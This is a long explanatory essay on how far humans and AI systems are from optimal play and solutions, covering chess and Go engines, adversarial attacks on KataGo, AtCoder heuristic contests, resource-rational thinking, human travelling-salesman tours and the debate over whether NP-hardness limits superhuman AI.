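Most experts expect perfect chess to end in a draw. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* notes that the vast majority of games between engines, and of correspondence games in which people may use engines, are already drawn. So many draws make it hard to tell how far engines are from perfect play. If a perfect player won one game in ten against Stockfish and drew the rest, it would score 55%, equivalent to a lead of only 35 Elo points.

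How far an engine can outperform people in actual games depends on their errors as well as on the theoretical result of the game. A perfect player never turns a won position into a draw or a drawn one into a loss, but it need not choose moves that are difficult to answer. If it chose arbitrarily among the moves that keep a draw, it might draw with grandmasters more often than Stockfish does. A position in which Leela is a knight down may be lost against perfect defence, but Leela wins many such games because people do not defend perfectly.

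Go is scored in points, which makes it easier to estimate how far engines are from perfect play. Morse is fairly confident that a perfect player would beat KataGo by less than a full stone (about 14 points), and thinks the margin would probably be no more than seven or eight points. He bases this on how little strong engines gain against each other. But engines that learn in similar ways may share blind spots, so close games between them are weak evidence that both play almost perfectly.

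If Morse is right and Shin is about two stones below KataGo, the best human is at most about three stones from perfect play. A contributor to the *Code Name* discussion recalls a similar guess by Go Seigen, one of the great players of the twentieth century. He supposedly said that against God he would be unsure of the outcome with a two-stone handicap, fairly sure of winning with three stones, and willing to bet his life with four.

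Exact solvers can solve some endgame puzzles in which most of the board is settled. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) compares KataGo's moves with an exact solver's on such puzzles. The comparison reveals real errors, but only in the part of the game where the fewest possibilities remain.

### Playing with little or no search

Engines look at far more positions than people do, so their lead might come entirely from speed. Neural networks let us test this because they can propose a move from the current position alone. In 2017, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind gave the full AlphaGo Zero program an Elo rating of 5,185 and its network without search a rating of 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program.

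Even without search, the network was only about 90 points below the first version of AlphaGo on the same scale, and that version had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. So the network alone played at roughly professional level, and search accounted for most of the program's lead over the best human players.

The results in chess are similar. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on ten million games in which Stockfish had evaluated the possible moves. Without looking ahead, the network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess, which is about grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only about 2,300, probably because they exploit mistakes that people miss in fast games. This network also depended on search, since Stockfish used it to produce the training data.

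Morse thinks that Shin was better than KataGo at reading, the Go term for working out sequences of moves. In his view, KataGo's advantage came from judging positions more accurately, while Shin could foresee several outcomes but could not tell whether one would leave him ahead by seven points or nine. This is one expert's impression of three games, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo could examine 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds. But if Morse is even partly right, the machine's advantage comes from better heuristics for judging where a line of play leads, as well as from calculating more.

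### Strategies that beat KataGo

An engine can be far stronger than humans on average and still be vulnerable to particular opponents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could easily beat it.

The attacking program's most effective strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones around one of the attacker's groups, and then to surround the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Strong human players learned to do this without a computer's help and could beat KataGo consistently. The attack also worked against other strong Go engines that the program had never trained against.

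The Elo formula cannot represent these results because it assumes that each player has a single strength. If KataGo is far above people and people are far above the adversarial program, KataGo should beat that program almost every time, but the program wins. KataGo's rating describes its performance against typical opponents, not against one that searches for the play it handles worst.

KataGo's developers trained later versions on the positions that had fooled it, and Morse says the obvious attacks no longer work. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended engine. Most of the new attacks were variations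 on the ring attack.

These findings limit what one can infer from KataGo's strength, but it is still stronger than people in ordinary games. A computer discovered the attacks by playing KataGo repeatedly, and Shin did not use them in his match. Nobody has run a comparable search for the weaknesses of a human champion, who would not play millions of games and would learn from the losses.

### How human Go improved

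Human play has also improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a Go engine to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality rose significantly after superhuman engines appeared. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and those moves became better.

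Players may have improved partly by memorizing engine moves. In another study of professional games, Choi and colleagues found the largest gains in the opening, where players can copy what an engine recommends. In his second game against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo followed a standard sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board before the difficult fighting began. Morse thinks the sequence would have severely tested a player who had to work it out during the game.

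But memorised moves still make players stronger, and professionals have also learned general principles from engines that apply in new positions. Park Jung-sang, a professional player and commentator, told The Korea Times that without ten years of training with AI, a human would have found even a three-stone handicap difficult. If he is right, the best players of 2016 were at least a stone below what people could achieve, even though professionals had studied the game full-time for centuries. They had no examples of better play until engines provided them, so nobody could have known how much people could still improve.

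## Optimisation programming contests between people and AI systems

Some programming contests allow a cleaner comparison of heuristics than chess and Go, where engines examine far more positions than people do. The Japanese company AtCoder regularly holds AtCoder Heuristic Contests (AHC), in which participants write programs for hard optimisation problems. Every program gets the same running time on the same kind of processor, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

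A computer does all the solving in these contests, so they measure how well people and AI systems design heuristics, not how well they could solve an instance themselves.

### How a heuristic contest works

AtCoder runs optimisation contests, each with one new problem. It describes the goal as creating a better solution to a problem whose optimum is difficult to find. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 past problems into a benchmark for AI systems. It reports that short contests last about four hours and long ones one to two weeks, and that each attracts around 1,000 people. A program usually has 2 to 10 seconds to run on each input.

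Participants can submit improved programs throughout the contest and see each one's score on a set of hidden inputs. In long contests, AtCoder then ranks the final programs on a larger set of new inputs, so people gain little by tuning a program to the first set.

One past problem is about food deliveries. A courier starts from an office in the middle of a square map with sides of 800 units. There are 1,000 orders, each with a restaurant and a destination. The program has two seconds to choose exactly 50 orders and plan a round trip that visits each chosen restaurant before its destination. The courier can carry any number of meals at once, and distances follow the grid lines.

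There are about 9 × 10⁸⁴ ways to choose the orders, and each choice allows about 8 × 10¹⁴² sequences of stops. A route of length T earns

points = 10⁸ / (1,000 + T),

and a program's score is its total over 100 inputs. A route through 50 random orders in a random permitted sequence would be about 54,000 units long and earn about 1,800 points. A route of 5,000 units would earn 16,667 points, and one of 4,500 units would earn 18,182. Saving 500 units is therefore worth about 1,500 points on the good route but only 17 on the random one. Other contests use other formulas, so a lead of 10% in one of them can mean something quite different from a lead of 10% in another.

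### Simulated annealing and beam search

Many contestants use simulated annealing. For the delivery problem it could work like this:

1. Start with any valid route.
2. Make a random change, such as replacing one order with another or moving a stop.
3. If the route gets shorter, keep the change. If it gets longer by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/t), where t is a number called the temperature.
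4. Lower the temperature slightly, and repeat from step 2 until the time runs out.

A change that adds 30 units to the route has a 74% chance of being accepted at a temperature of 100, but only 5% at a temperature of 10. Early in the run, when the temperature is high, the program can escape from a mediocre route by first making it worse. Near the end, it accepts almost nothing but improvements. The result tends to be better the more changes the program can try in two seconds, so contestants work hard to make each trial fast.

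Beam search instead builds many partial solutions at once and keeps only the best. The number it keeps is the width of the beam, and a beam of width 1 is a greedy rule. A wider beam can recover from a bad first step, but it still discards partial solutions that look poor early and would have led to good results later.

### The 2025 final

AtCoder invites its best contestants to an annual final in Tokyo. At the final on 16 July 2025, twelve people and a system from OpenAI, which was also a sponsor, had ten hours to work on one problem. The system worked without human help and under the same rules as the people, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

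The task was to guide robots across a grid to their destinations with as few commands as possible. Before the robots moved, a program could add walls and sort the robots into groups that moved together. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) gives the time limit as two seconds.

Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, thought that a program to optimise the groups, routes and walls together would take too long to write. *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'* (홍, 2026) describes how he instead put the robots in a single group, sent them along a set route and had the program improve the positions of the walls. Any robots that missed their destinations moved individually at the end. Dębiak prefers simple methods because he can test and change them quickly, and he loses little time if an idea is wrong.

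Dębiak won with 1,812,272,558,909 points against 1,654,675,725,406 for OpenAI's system, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). His score was 9.5% higher, but this doesn't mean his robots needed 9.5% fewer commands. OpenAI's system had led for most of the contest and finished ahead of the other 11 people. Dębiak had slept only about ten hours in the previous three days, so he might have done better if rested. He warned afterwards against drawing firm conclusions from one contest.

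### ALE-Agent's win in AHC058

Five months later, on 14 December 2025, an AI system won AHC058, a four-hour contest, against 804 people. Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, had entered its ALE-Agent, which uses language models to write many programs in parallel. It tests them, keeps the best and summarises what it has learned for the next round. ALE-Agent made its first submission after two hours and immediately took the lead. After a close race with yosupo, the eventual runner-up, it retook the lead about half an hour later and kept it.

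The problem resembled a computer game in which the player invests in machines. It had ten types of machine, each with four levels. Machines at the lowest level made apples, and each higher level built machines of the level below. The program could upgrade one machine per turn for 500 turns, at costs that varied widely, and had to end with as many apples as possible.

*AHC 058 解説* (itigo, 2025) lists the scores of six methods and the rank each would have reached. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the AHC 058 problem, uses the name itigo on AtCoder.

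| Method | Points | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Simple greedy rule | 454.9 million | 680 |
| Simulated annealing | 828.0 million | 46 |
| Better greedy rule | 831.4 million | 31 |
| Better greedy rule, then simulated annealing | 843.1 million | 12 |
| Beam search, width 5,000 | 844.0 million | 10 |
| Beam search, then simulated annealing | 846.3 million | 5 |

Simulated annealing was good at choosing when to upgrade a machine but bad at choosing which type to concentrate on, because switching to an expensive, more productive type meant changing much of the plan at once. Beam search had the opposite strengths, so combining the two worked best.

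The leading programs in the table also had similar scores. The method that would have come 5th earned only 2.2% more points than the one that would have come 46th, so a first place need not mean a large lead in points.

### Virtual power

ALE-Agent's program also began with a greedy rule and continued with simulated annealing. The greedy rule valued machines that were not yet running as if they already were, an idea that Sakana AI calls "Virtual Power" and *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, 2026) calls "virtual capacity".

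A simplified, invented example shows why this can help. Suppose one machine will make 10 apples a turn once the program activates it, and a second machine, the builder, makes one copy of it every turn. The copies make nothing until the activation, so a greedy rule that counts only current output values the builder at zero. If the rule instead treats the apple machine as already active, then with 20 turns left, the first copy would work for 19 turns, the next for 18 and so on, for a total of 190 machine-turns and 1,900 apples. The rule can then compare this value with the builder's cost, and may buy the builder early enough for the copies to accumulate.

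The experts Sakana AI consulted emphasised the program's large changes to the plan rather than this idea, which press reports presented as the key to the victory. Besides small changes, the program's simulated annealing used three kinds of large change, which rebuilt much of the plan with greedy rules. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the heuristic contests at AtCoder, thinks these gave ALE-Agent its advantage. They let the program switch to a different type of machine in one step, which addresses the weakness of ordinary simulated annealing on this problem. Yosupo's program used large changes too, but ALE-Agent's were more varied.

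Nochide had expected the problem to be difficult for language models. He was stunned by the result and said he had not anticipated ALE-Agent's method of simulated annealing. But he thought people had still done better on the greedy part. He had also considered insight from experiments necessary, but did not find it in the agent's logs. He attributed the agent's win to an overwhelming number of trials combined with reasoning. If he is right, virtual power was a clever detail but probably not the reason ALE-Agent won.

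### The 2026 final

In July 2026 OpenAI's system returned to the finals and won by a wide margin. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) sets out the rules. The contest had one problem and ran over two days, with no submissions allowed between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. After the contest, AtCoder tested each participant's last program on new inputs. AtCoder offered an extra 600,000 yen to any person who finished first and beat the AI, but nobody did.

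The organisers had chosen a problem they hoped would favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak wrote that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

The guess is useful because it expresses the lead in time, which is easier to interpret than points. It implies that the best people could have reached the winning score with a few more days, which would have at least doubled the length of the contest. However, OpenAI's system could presumably have improved its program further in that time.

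OpenAI's system also won the separate algorithm division, where programs have to give exact answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it earned 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human contestant. These scores don't measure its lead in the heuristic final, which is a different kind of contest.

### Equal running time but unequal preparation

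The finished programs ran under equal conditions, but ALE-Agent could write and test programs faster than any person could. During AHC058, it made 4,773 calls to two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 a minute. Sakana AI puts the total cost at about $1,300.

A mid-2025 experiment suggests how much computation matters. Imajuku and colleagues tested versions of ALE-Agent on ten past problems and scored them on AtCoder's performance scale, which resembles Elo ratings and usually runs from 0 to 3,500. A version with expert advice on standard techniques averaged 1,264. Adding a broader search that generated many more programs raised the average to 1,879 and the cost per problem from $11 to $100. The new version also chose its candidate programs differently, so the extra computation may not explain the whole gain.

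The agent did much better in short contests, where it averaged 2,285, than in long ones, where it averaged 1,474. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that people have time to try only a few approaches in a short contest, while the agent could try about 1,000 programs. AHC058 was a short contest, which probably helped the agent. The OpenAI system's win in 2026 is harder to explain this way, because the finalists had two days and the organisers had tried to choose a problem that suited the finalists.

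As a group, the people in AHC058 also made many attempts. If all 804 had worked for the full four hours, they would have spent more than 3,200 hours on the problem, and ALE-Agent had to beat the best of their programs. That much skilled labour would cost far more than $1,300. The people could also test their programs on computers, but they could not freely use the same kind of help as ALE-Agent. The rules of the previous contest, AtCoder's AHC057, prohibited some uses of generative AI.

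### How far one win can be generalised

Each contest has only one problem, so winning one is weak evidence of general skill. An agent with a 10% chance of winning each contest would have a 65% chance of winning at least one of ten. ALE-Agent had entered several contests before AHC058 without winning any.

After its win, ALE-Agent had a virtual rating of 2,592, equivalent to 66th place among active users. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) lists the human finalist eijirou at 3,281. ALE-Agent was therefore very strong, but well below the best people overall.

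Even this rating may overstate its ability. AtCoder designed its ratings to reward exceptional results without punishing poor ones, which can favour AI systems because they tend to be less consistent than people. When Imajuku and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, its rating put it in the top 12% of people but its average performance only in the top 22%. But ratings can also be too low for someone who has entered only a few contests.

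These contests also can't show how close anyone is to the optimum, because nobody knows the optimum for most of the problems. Imajuku and colleagues note that participants often beat the best contest score when they keep working after the contest ends. The best human program from a four-hour contest is therefore often worse than what people can write with more time, and the optimum may be better still.

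### AI-designed heuristics on standard problems

Contest problems are new, so an AI system competes with programs that people wrote in hours or days, whereas on standard problems it has to improve on decades of specialist work. The best heuristics for the TSP already come within 0.02% of the optimum, so little room remains for improvement.

Satisfiability solvers leave more room for superhuman AI. Regular competitions run them on the same formulas with the same time limit. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), Yu and colleagues at Nvidia had language-model agents repeatedly rewrite solvers from the 2024 competition. The resulting solvers outperformed the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition. Because the agents started from excellent human code, this is evidence that AI systems can improve the best existing heuristics, but not that they could have invented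 them from scratch.

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had written a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, a problem similar to packing items of different sizes into bins. According to the company, the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise be idle because the jobs do not fit together well.

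## What more computation buys a limited problem solver

A heuristic that wins a contest with a two-second limit may be a poor choice for a program that has an hour to run, or a tenth of a second. Some psychologists likewise judge human thinking by how well people use the time, memory and computation they have.

### The best heuristic for a given budget

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, call a way of thinking resource-rational if it makes the best possible use of limited resources. They took the idea from AI research, where a program is "bounded optimal" if no other program would do better on the same hardware. For a single decision, the resource-rational heuristic is the h that maximises

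E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h],

where E means the expected value and u measures how much the result is worth. The cost covers the time and mental resources that the heuristic uses up, valued at what the person could have gained by spending them on something else. Only heuristics that the person's brain can carry out are in the running.

In a hypothetical example, a driver has to plan a round trip whose shortest possible length is 100 km, and each kilometre costs €1. A quick sketch takes one minute and produces a 110 km trip, while a careful method takes 11 minutes and produces a 103 km trip.

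| Method | Driving cost | Planning time | Total if a minute of planning costs €1 | Total if it costs €0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick sketch | €110 | 1 minute | €111.00 | €110.10 |
| Careful method | €103 | 11 minutes | €114.00 | €104.10 |

The careful method saves €7 of driving but takes ten more minutes of planning, so it is better only if a minute of planning costs less than 70 cents. When planning becomes ten times cheaper, the driver should switch to the careful method. A driver who thought ten times faster should also switch, because its 11 minutes of planning would shrink to 66 seconds.

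The quick sketch can therefore be the right method for a person but a poor one for a computer. Concorde finds the shortest tour through a few dozen cities in about a millisecond, so someone using a computer has no reason to accept a tour of 103 km, let alone 110. Memory also matters, because a computer can easily store the table that solves a knapsack problem, while a person cannot keep it in mind. Even if psychologists proved that people make perfect use of their brains, we could not infer from this how much better a solver with more time and memory could do.

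### How chess players ration their time

Online chess is a good test of whether people ration their thinking sensibly, because time spent on one move leaves less for later ones. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025), Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues analysed 12.5 million Lichess games. For each position, they compared the move Stockfish chooses when it searches one move ahead with the move it chooses when it searches 15 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. They defined the benefit of thinking as the difference in the chance of winning between the two moves. If the first move gives a 30% chance of winning and the second gives 70%, the benefit is 0.4. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero.

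In all 11 time controls, players thought for longer when the benefit was greater. In games with ten minutes per player, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move with a benefit of 0.4 than on one with no benefit. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was closer among stronger players, but even for them the correlation within a game was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time had other causes.

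One of those causes is that nobody can know the benefit of thinking before they have done it. Russek and colleagues therefore also estimated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look similar and their true values are uncertain. Players spent longer on such positions even when a deeper search would not have changed the move.

People who think longer where it helps more may still think for too long overall. Ideally, chess players would stop thinking about a move once another second on it would raise their chance of winning no more than saving that second for later. Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, tested whether players do this, using about 25 million Lichess moves from games that gave each player between 15 seconds and 15 minutes. Howard estimated the value of saving a second from how players' chances of winning depended on the time left on their clocks,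 and the value of using it from how much their moves improved when the rules of the game allowed them more time.

For the most skilled players, Howard found no significant difference between what they gained by thinking longer about a move and what they lost by having less time for later ones. Weaker players spent too long on their moves, particularly when they were already short of time. Lichess beeps and changes the clock's colour when time runs low. After this warning, players moved faster and made bigger mistakes. The weaker ones reacted more strongly, as one would expect if they had been moving too slowly. So rationing thinking time well seems to be at least partly a skill, although the better players may also have had a natural talent for it.

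### More planning in less time

Practice can also change how much planning a person does in a given time. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, far too many for a person to work through.

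The researchers modeled each player with a program that scores a position by counting certain patterns of pieces, searches ahead along the most promising lines of play and drops the poor ones. It also skips some patterns at random, as an inattentive person might. The program predicted about 41% of people's moves, far more than chance.

Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions and improved by 90 Elo points, enough for an expected score of 63% against their earlier selves. In the model, deeper planning added 36 points and fewer oversights added 46, while slightly worse judgement of patterns subtracted about 7. These estimates are rough and add up to 75 points rather than 90. Planning depth rose by about one move even though people played faster. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experienced players recognise the important patterns more quickly, which leaves time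 to consider more positions. They found the same increase in depth among 1,000 users of a mobile app.

No one can observe planning depth directly, so these numbers depend on the model. By its estimate, people plan four to six moves ahead, more than players report. The estimates fell when the researchers let the model stop searching once its choice was unlikely to change, but depth still increased with practice.

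In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time they planned further ahead but did not play better. According to the model, they overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of the extra planning. Chess engines, by contrast, get stronger with every doubling of search tested. Chess players also tend to make better moves when they have more time, so the result may apply only to this game or to people who had just learned it. Still, a solver that makes errors along the way can waste much of its extra computation.

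### Costs chosen to fit the behaviour

A common objection to resource rationality is that it can explain any behavior. If the driver in the example sketches a quick tour, a psychologist can conclude that a minute of planning costs the driver more than 70 cents, and if the driver plans carefully, that it costs less. Either choice then looks rational, though the theory predicted neither. Lieder and Griffiths' method seems open to this objection, because its last step lets researchers revise the limits they assumed if the predictions turn out wrong.

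Researchers can solve this problem by separately measuring what a person gives up by thinking longer, or by estimating it from one task and using it to predict behaviour in another. If each minute really costs the driver more than 70 cents, the driver should also refuse to spend ten minutes to save €5 elsewhere. In chess, researchers can use the results of games to measure how much a player loses by using up time on the clock, and Howard's weaker players failed this test. Lieder and Griffiths describe another failure, in experiments where people judge, for example, whether more dots are moving left or right. Researchers can calculate how long a person should watch to earn the most per second, and people watch for longer than that.

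Lieder and Griffiths also present resource rationality mainly as a way to generate hypotheses, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. This makes the theory more defensible, but it also means we can't assume that people use their mental resources well. None of the experiments on tours and knapsacks measured what participants gave up by thinking for another second. In the WeChat game, where pay depended on the number of completed blocks, even a very careless tour could count as rational.

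### Who finds the best heuristic?

Iris van Rooij, one of the researchers who proposed that people avoid crossings, has pointed out that if people use the best heuristic their brains can run, some process must have found it, and finding it may itself be intractable. Suppose a rule has to answer yes or no based on ten facts, each true or false. The facts can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and a rule can give either answer to each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. A search through that many candidates is not necessarily hard, as Concorde's success with tours shows, but there is no guarantee of a shortcut.

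Lieder and Griffiths reply that people rarely have to search for heuristics themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the searching. But those processes have to search within limits too, since evolution has had a limited number of generations and a person has only one lifetime to learn. Lieder and Griffiths accept that these limits exist and that people may need "heuristics for choosing heuristics".

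Human heuristics are therefore probably good given the brain's limits, but not the best it could run. The recent improvement in human Go also suggests this, since professionals learned better moves from engines while their brains' limits stayed the same.

### The best of 139 tours

A solver can also use extra computation to rerun the same heuristic and keep the best result. An average of 139 people drew a tour through each map in the WeChat game, and Yan and colleagues report the length of the shortest tour. The last column of the table multiplies the average drawing time by 139.

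| Cities | Mean gap | Gap of the best human tour | Combined drawing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 8 minutes |
| 12 | 7.2% | 0.0% | 10 minutes |
| 15 | 8.4% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| 19 | 9.8% | 0.1% | 16 minutes |
| 24 | 11.0% | 0.3% | 20 minutes |

On 24-city problems, about 20 minutes of hurried work, spread over many people, reduced the gap from 11.0% to 0.3%. Nobody had to be unusually good at the task. The method works because anyone can measure two tours and keep the shorter one without knowing the optimum. It improved the tours of Yan and colleagues' neural network for the same reason. It would be much less useful for choosing a chess move, because there is no simple way to tell which of 139 suggestions is best.

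One person with 139 attempts might not do as well as 139 people, because people tend to repeat their own mistakes. But a computer that builds tours partly at random can make thousands of varied attempts in a second.

### How far repetition can go

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of finding the shortest tour, whatever happened in the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

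1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 2%, the chance that at least one of 139 attempts succeeds is about 94%. If p = 0.02%, the chance is only about 3%. In the WeChat game, the share of optimal tours at 24 cities was roughly zero, and both values of p would look like zero on a graph. A success rate close to zero therefore doesn't show whether repeated attempts would probably solve the problem.

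The formula overestimates success if some maps mislead nearly everyone. Suppose p is 4% on half of the maps and zero on the rest. The average is still 2%, but 139 attempts would find the shortest tour on only about half of the maps instead of 94%.

If p shrinks by a constant factor with every added city, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially. For example, if a solver has a 90% chance of getting each next city right, p is 0.9ⁿ for n cities. The table gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of finding the shortest tour, both for this solver and for one with a 99% chance of getting each city right.

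| Cities | 90% of choices right | 99% of choices right |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 37 | 2 |
| 50 | 580 | 4 |
| 100 | 113,000 | 7 |
| 200 | 4.2 billion | 21 |

On small maps, the weaker solver can make up for its mistakes with a few dozen attempts, but at 200 cities it would need billions. Making a thousand times as many attempts would let it handle about 66 more cities, while the better solver could handle about 690 more. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially for both solvers. But for any realistic number of attempts, the better solver can handle maps about ten times as large, so a modest improvement in each choice helps far more than many extra attempts.

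Repeated attempts also become less useful for finding merely good tours as maps grow. A long tour has many parts, and someone who draws some badly usually draws others well, so the percentage gap varies less between tours of a large map than between tours of a small one. Suppose the average gap is 11% on both a small map and one with four times as many cities, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points on the small map and 2 on the large one. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the best of 139 attempts is typically about 2.6 standard deviations better than average, which would be a gap of about 0.5% on the small map but nearly 6% on the large one.

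### Revising instead of starting again

A solver can avoid much of this waste by keeping the good parts of an earlier attempt. Suppose a person gets each half of a tour right 2% of the time. If they start from scratch every time, they will get both halves right once in 2,500 attempts on average. If they could recognise a correct half and keep it, they would need about 50 attempts for each half, or 100 in total. Feedback on the tour's length helps, because if they change only one half and the tour gets shorter, that half must have improved.

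In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) had 28 participants each work on the same 28 maps. After every complete tour, participants saw how much longer it was than the shortest possible tour, and they could try again as often as they liked. They made 230 attempts each on average, or about eight per map, over 2.6 hours. Their last tours were significantly shorter than their first.

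To study how people improved their tours, Acuña and Parada compared each new attempt with the person's previous best. They scored each attempt as the share of kept links that belonged to the optimal tour, minus the share of removed links that did. For example, if a person keeps 16 links, 14 of them optimal, and removes four, one of them optimal, the score is 14/16 − 1/4, or 0.625. Changing links at random would score zero on average. People scored significantly above zero, so they tended to keep optimal links and replace the others, even though they were never shown which links were wrong.

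On one map, a participant found the shortest tour in 16 attempts, while simulated annealing needed 1,600 steps in the best of 1,000 runs. Acuña and Parada take this as a sign of how efficiently people search. But each annealing step is one small change to the tour, and a computer makes 1,600 of them in a fraction of a second. People may also have considered many changes before they drew each new tour.

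The participants were computing students who had reached the final of a "Traveling Salesman Championship" with prizes for the top three. Sixty-eight students had entered, and only those who came within 5% of the optimum on every map qualified. The experiment therefore shows what selected, motivated people can do with feedback, but not how many others could do the same.

Even these students gained less from their later attempts. The score for choosing which links to change fell by up to 3.8% for every eight further attempts on a map, which Acuña and Parada interpret as people running out of ideas. Part of the fall may instead be because a tour close to the optimum has few wrong links left to remove. Students who made more attempts ended up with shorter tours, but each further improvement took more attempts than the last.

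## Does a small gap to the optimum leave little room above humans?

The best of about 139 hurried human tours through 24 cities was on average only 0.3% longer than the shortest possible tour. No AI system could shorten such tours by more than that on average. Some people argue from cases like this that superhuman AI would gain little on most of the hard problems that matter.

### The ceiling argument

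In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many important problems are NP-hard.
2. No person or machine can find the best solution to every large instance of such a problem in a reasonable time, so everyone has to use heuristics.
3. People's heuristics already produce solutions close to the best possible one.
4. A slightly better solution is worth only slightly more.
5. Superhuman AI could therefore achieve only slightly more than people on these problems.

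The conclusion follows from the third and fourth premises alone. If people are close to the best solution and the last few per cent are worth little, there is little to gain even when the problem is easy to solve. NP-hardness matters only where people are far from the optimum, because it might then keep machines from getting much closer. The argument combines two separate limits on improvement, the optimum itself and the difficulty of computing it.

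Few people seem to have defended the whole argument, but several have argued for parts of it. The forum post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* points out that packing a suitcase, seating wedding guests and scheduling meetings are all NP-hard in general. People settle for a good enough answer, and finding a better one can take exponentially more computation, even for an AI system. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh adds that heuristics also have limits, so even a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problems well, "even approximately". Walsh still expects AI to surpass people, but he doubts that its intelligence will then grow exponentially.

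### Hard problems and self-improving AI

Much of the debate concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever more intelligent successors. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that this could happen if people built AI by an "extendible method", one they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, claimed that no such methods exist unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm.

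Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, replied that McDermott's definition of an extendible method demands too much, because an intelligence explosion would only require programs that vastly outperform people. Under the definition, each improved program must solve all instances of an NP-complete problem up to a certain size in polynomial time, and that size must grow with every improvement. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott agreed with this reply.

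McDermott also objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. For example, if each improvement is half as large as the one before, their total never exceeds twice the first. In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers answers that his argument stipulated improvements of at least a fixed size, though he admits he cannot prove that such improvements are possible. But a limit could lie far above human intelligence, and he would be surprised if evolution had come close to it.

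The writer Ramez Naam quantified a similar objection, quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, Naam argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure probably comes from √2/2, or 0.71, with an AI of intelligence 2 designing one of intelligence √2. But by the same rule, the team, with an intelligence of 1, could design only an AI of intelligence √1 = 1, and Naam assumed that it had designed one of intelligence 2.

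If the rule has to fit what the team achieved, a designer of intelligence x produces a successor of intelligence 2 × √x. The AI's successor then has an intelligence of 2.83, the next one 3.36, and the series approaches 4. Quadratic difficulty would still impose a ceiling in this model, at four times the team's intelligence. The model also assumes that every generation uses the same amount of computation, which Branwen considers unrealistic because an intelligent system could acquire more.

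Branwen also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that machines would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than ours to surpass people, not efficient ways to solve NP-hard problems.

### What a better solution is worth

A small gap limits the possible gain only if the value of a solution is roughly proportional to its quality. Suppose again that the shortest tour is 100 km, a person's tour is 110 km and a machine's is 101 km. The table shows what the person's and the machine's tours are worth for four invented purposes.

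| Purpose | Person's tour | Machine's tour |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries that cost €1 per km | costs €110 | costs €101 |
| Contest with a €1,000 prize for the shortest tour | wins nothing | wins €1,000 |
| Round trip in a van with a range of 105 km | van runs out of power | van gets home |
| Proof that no tour is shorter than 100 km | no proof | no proof |

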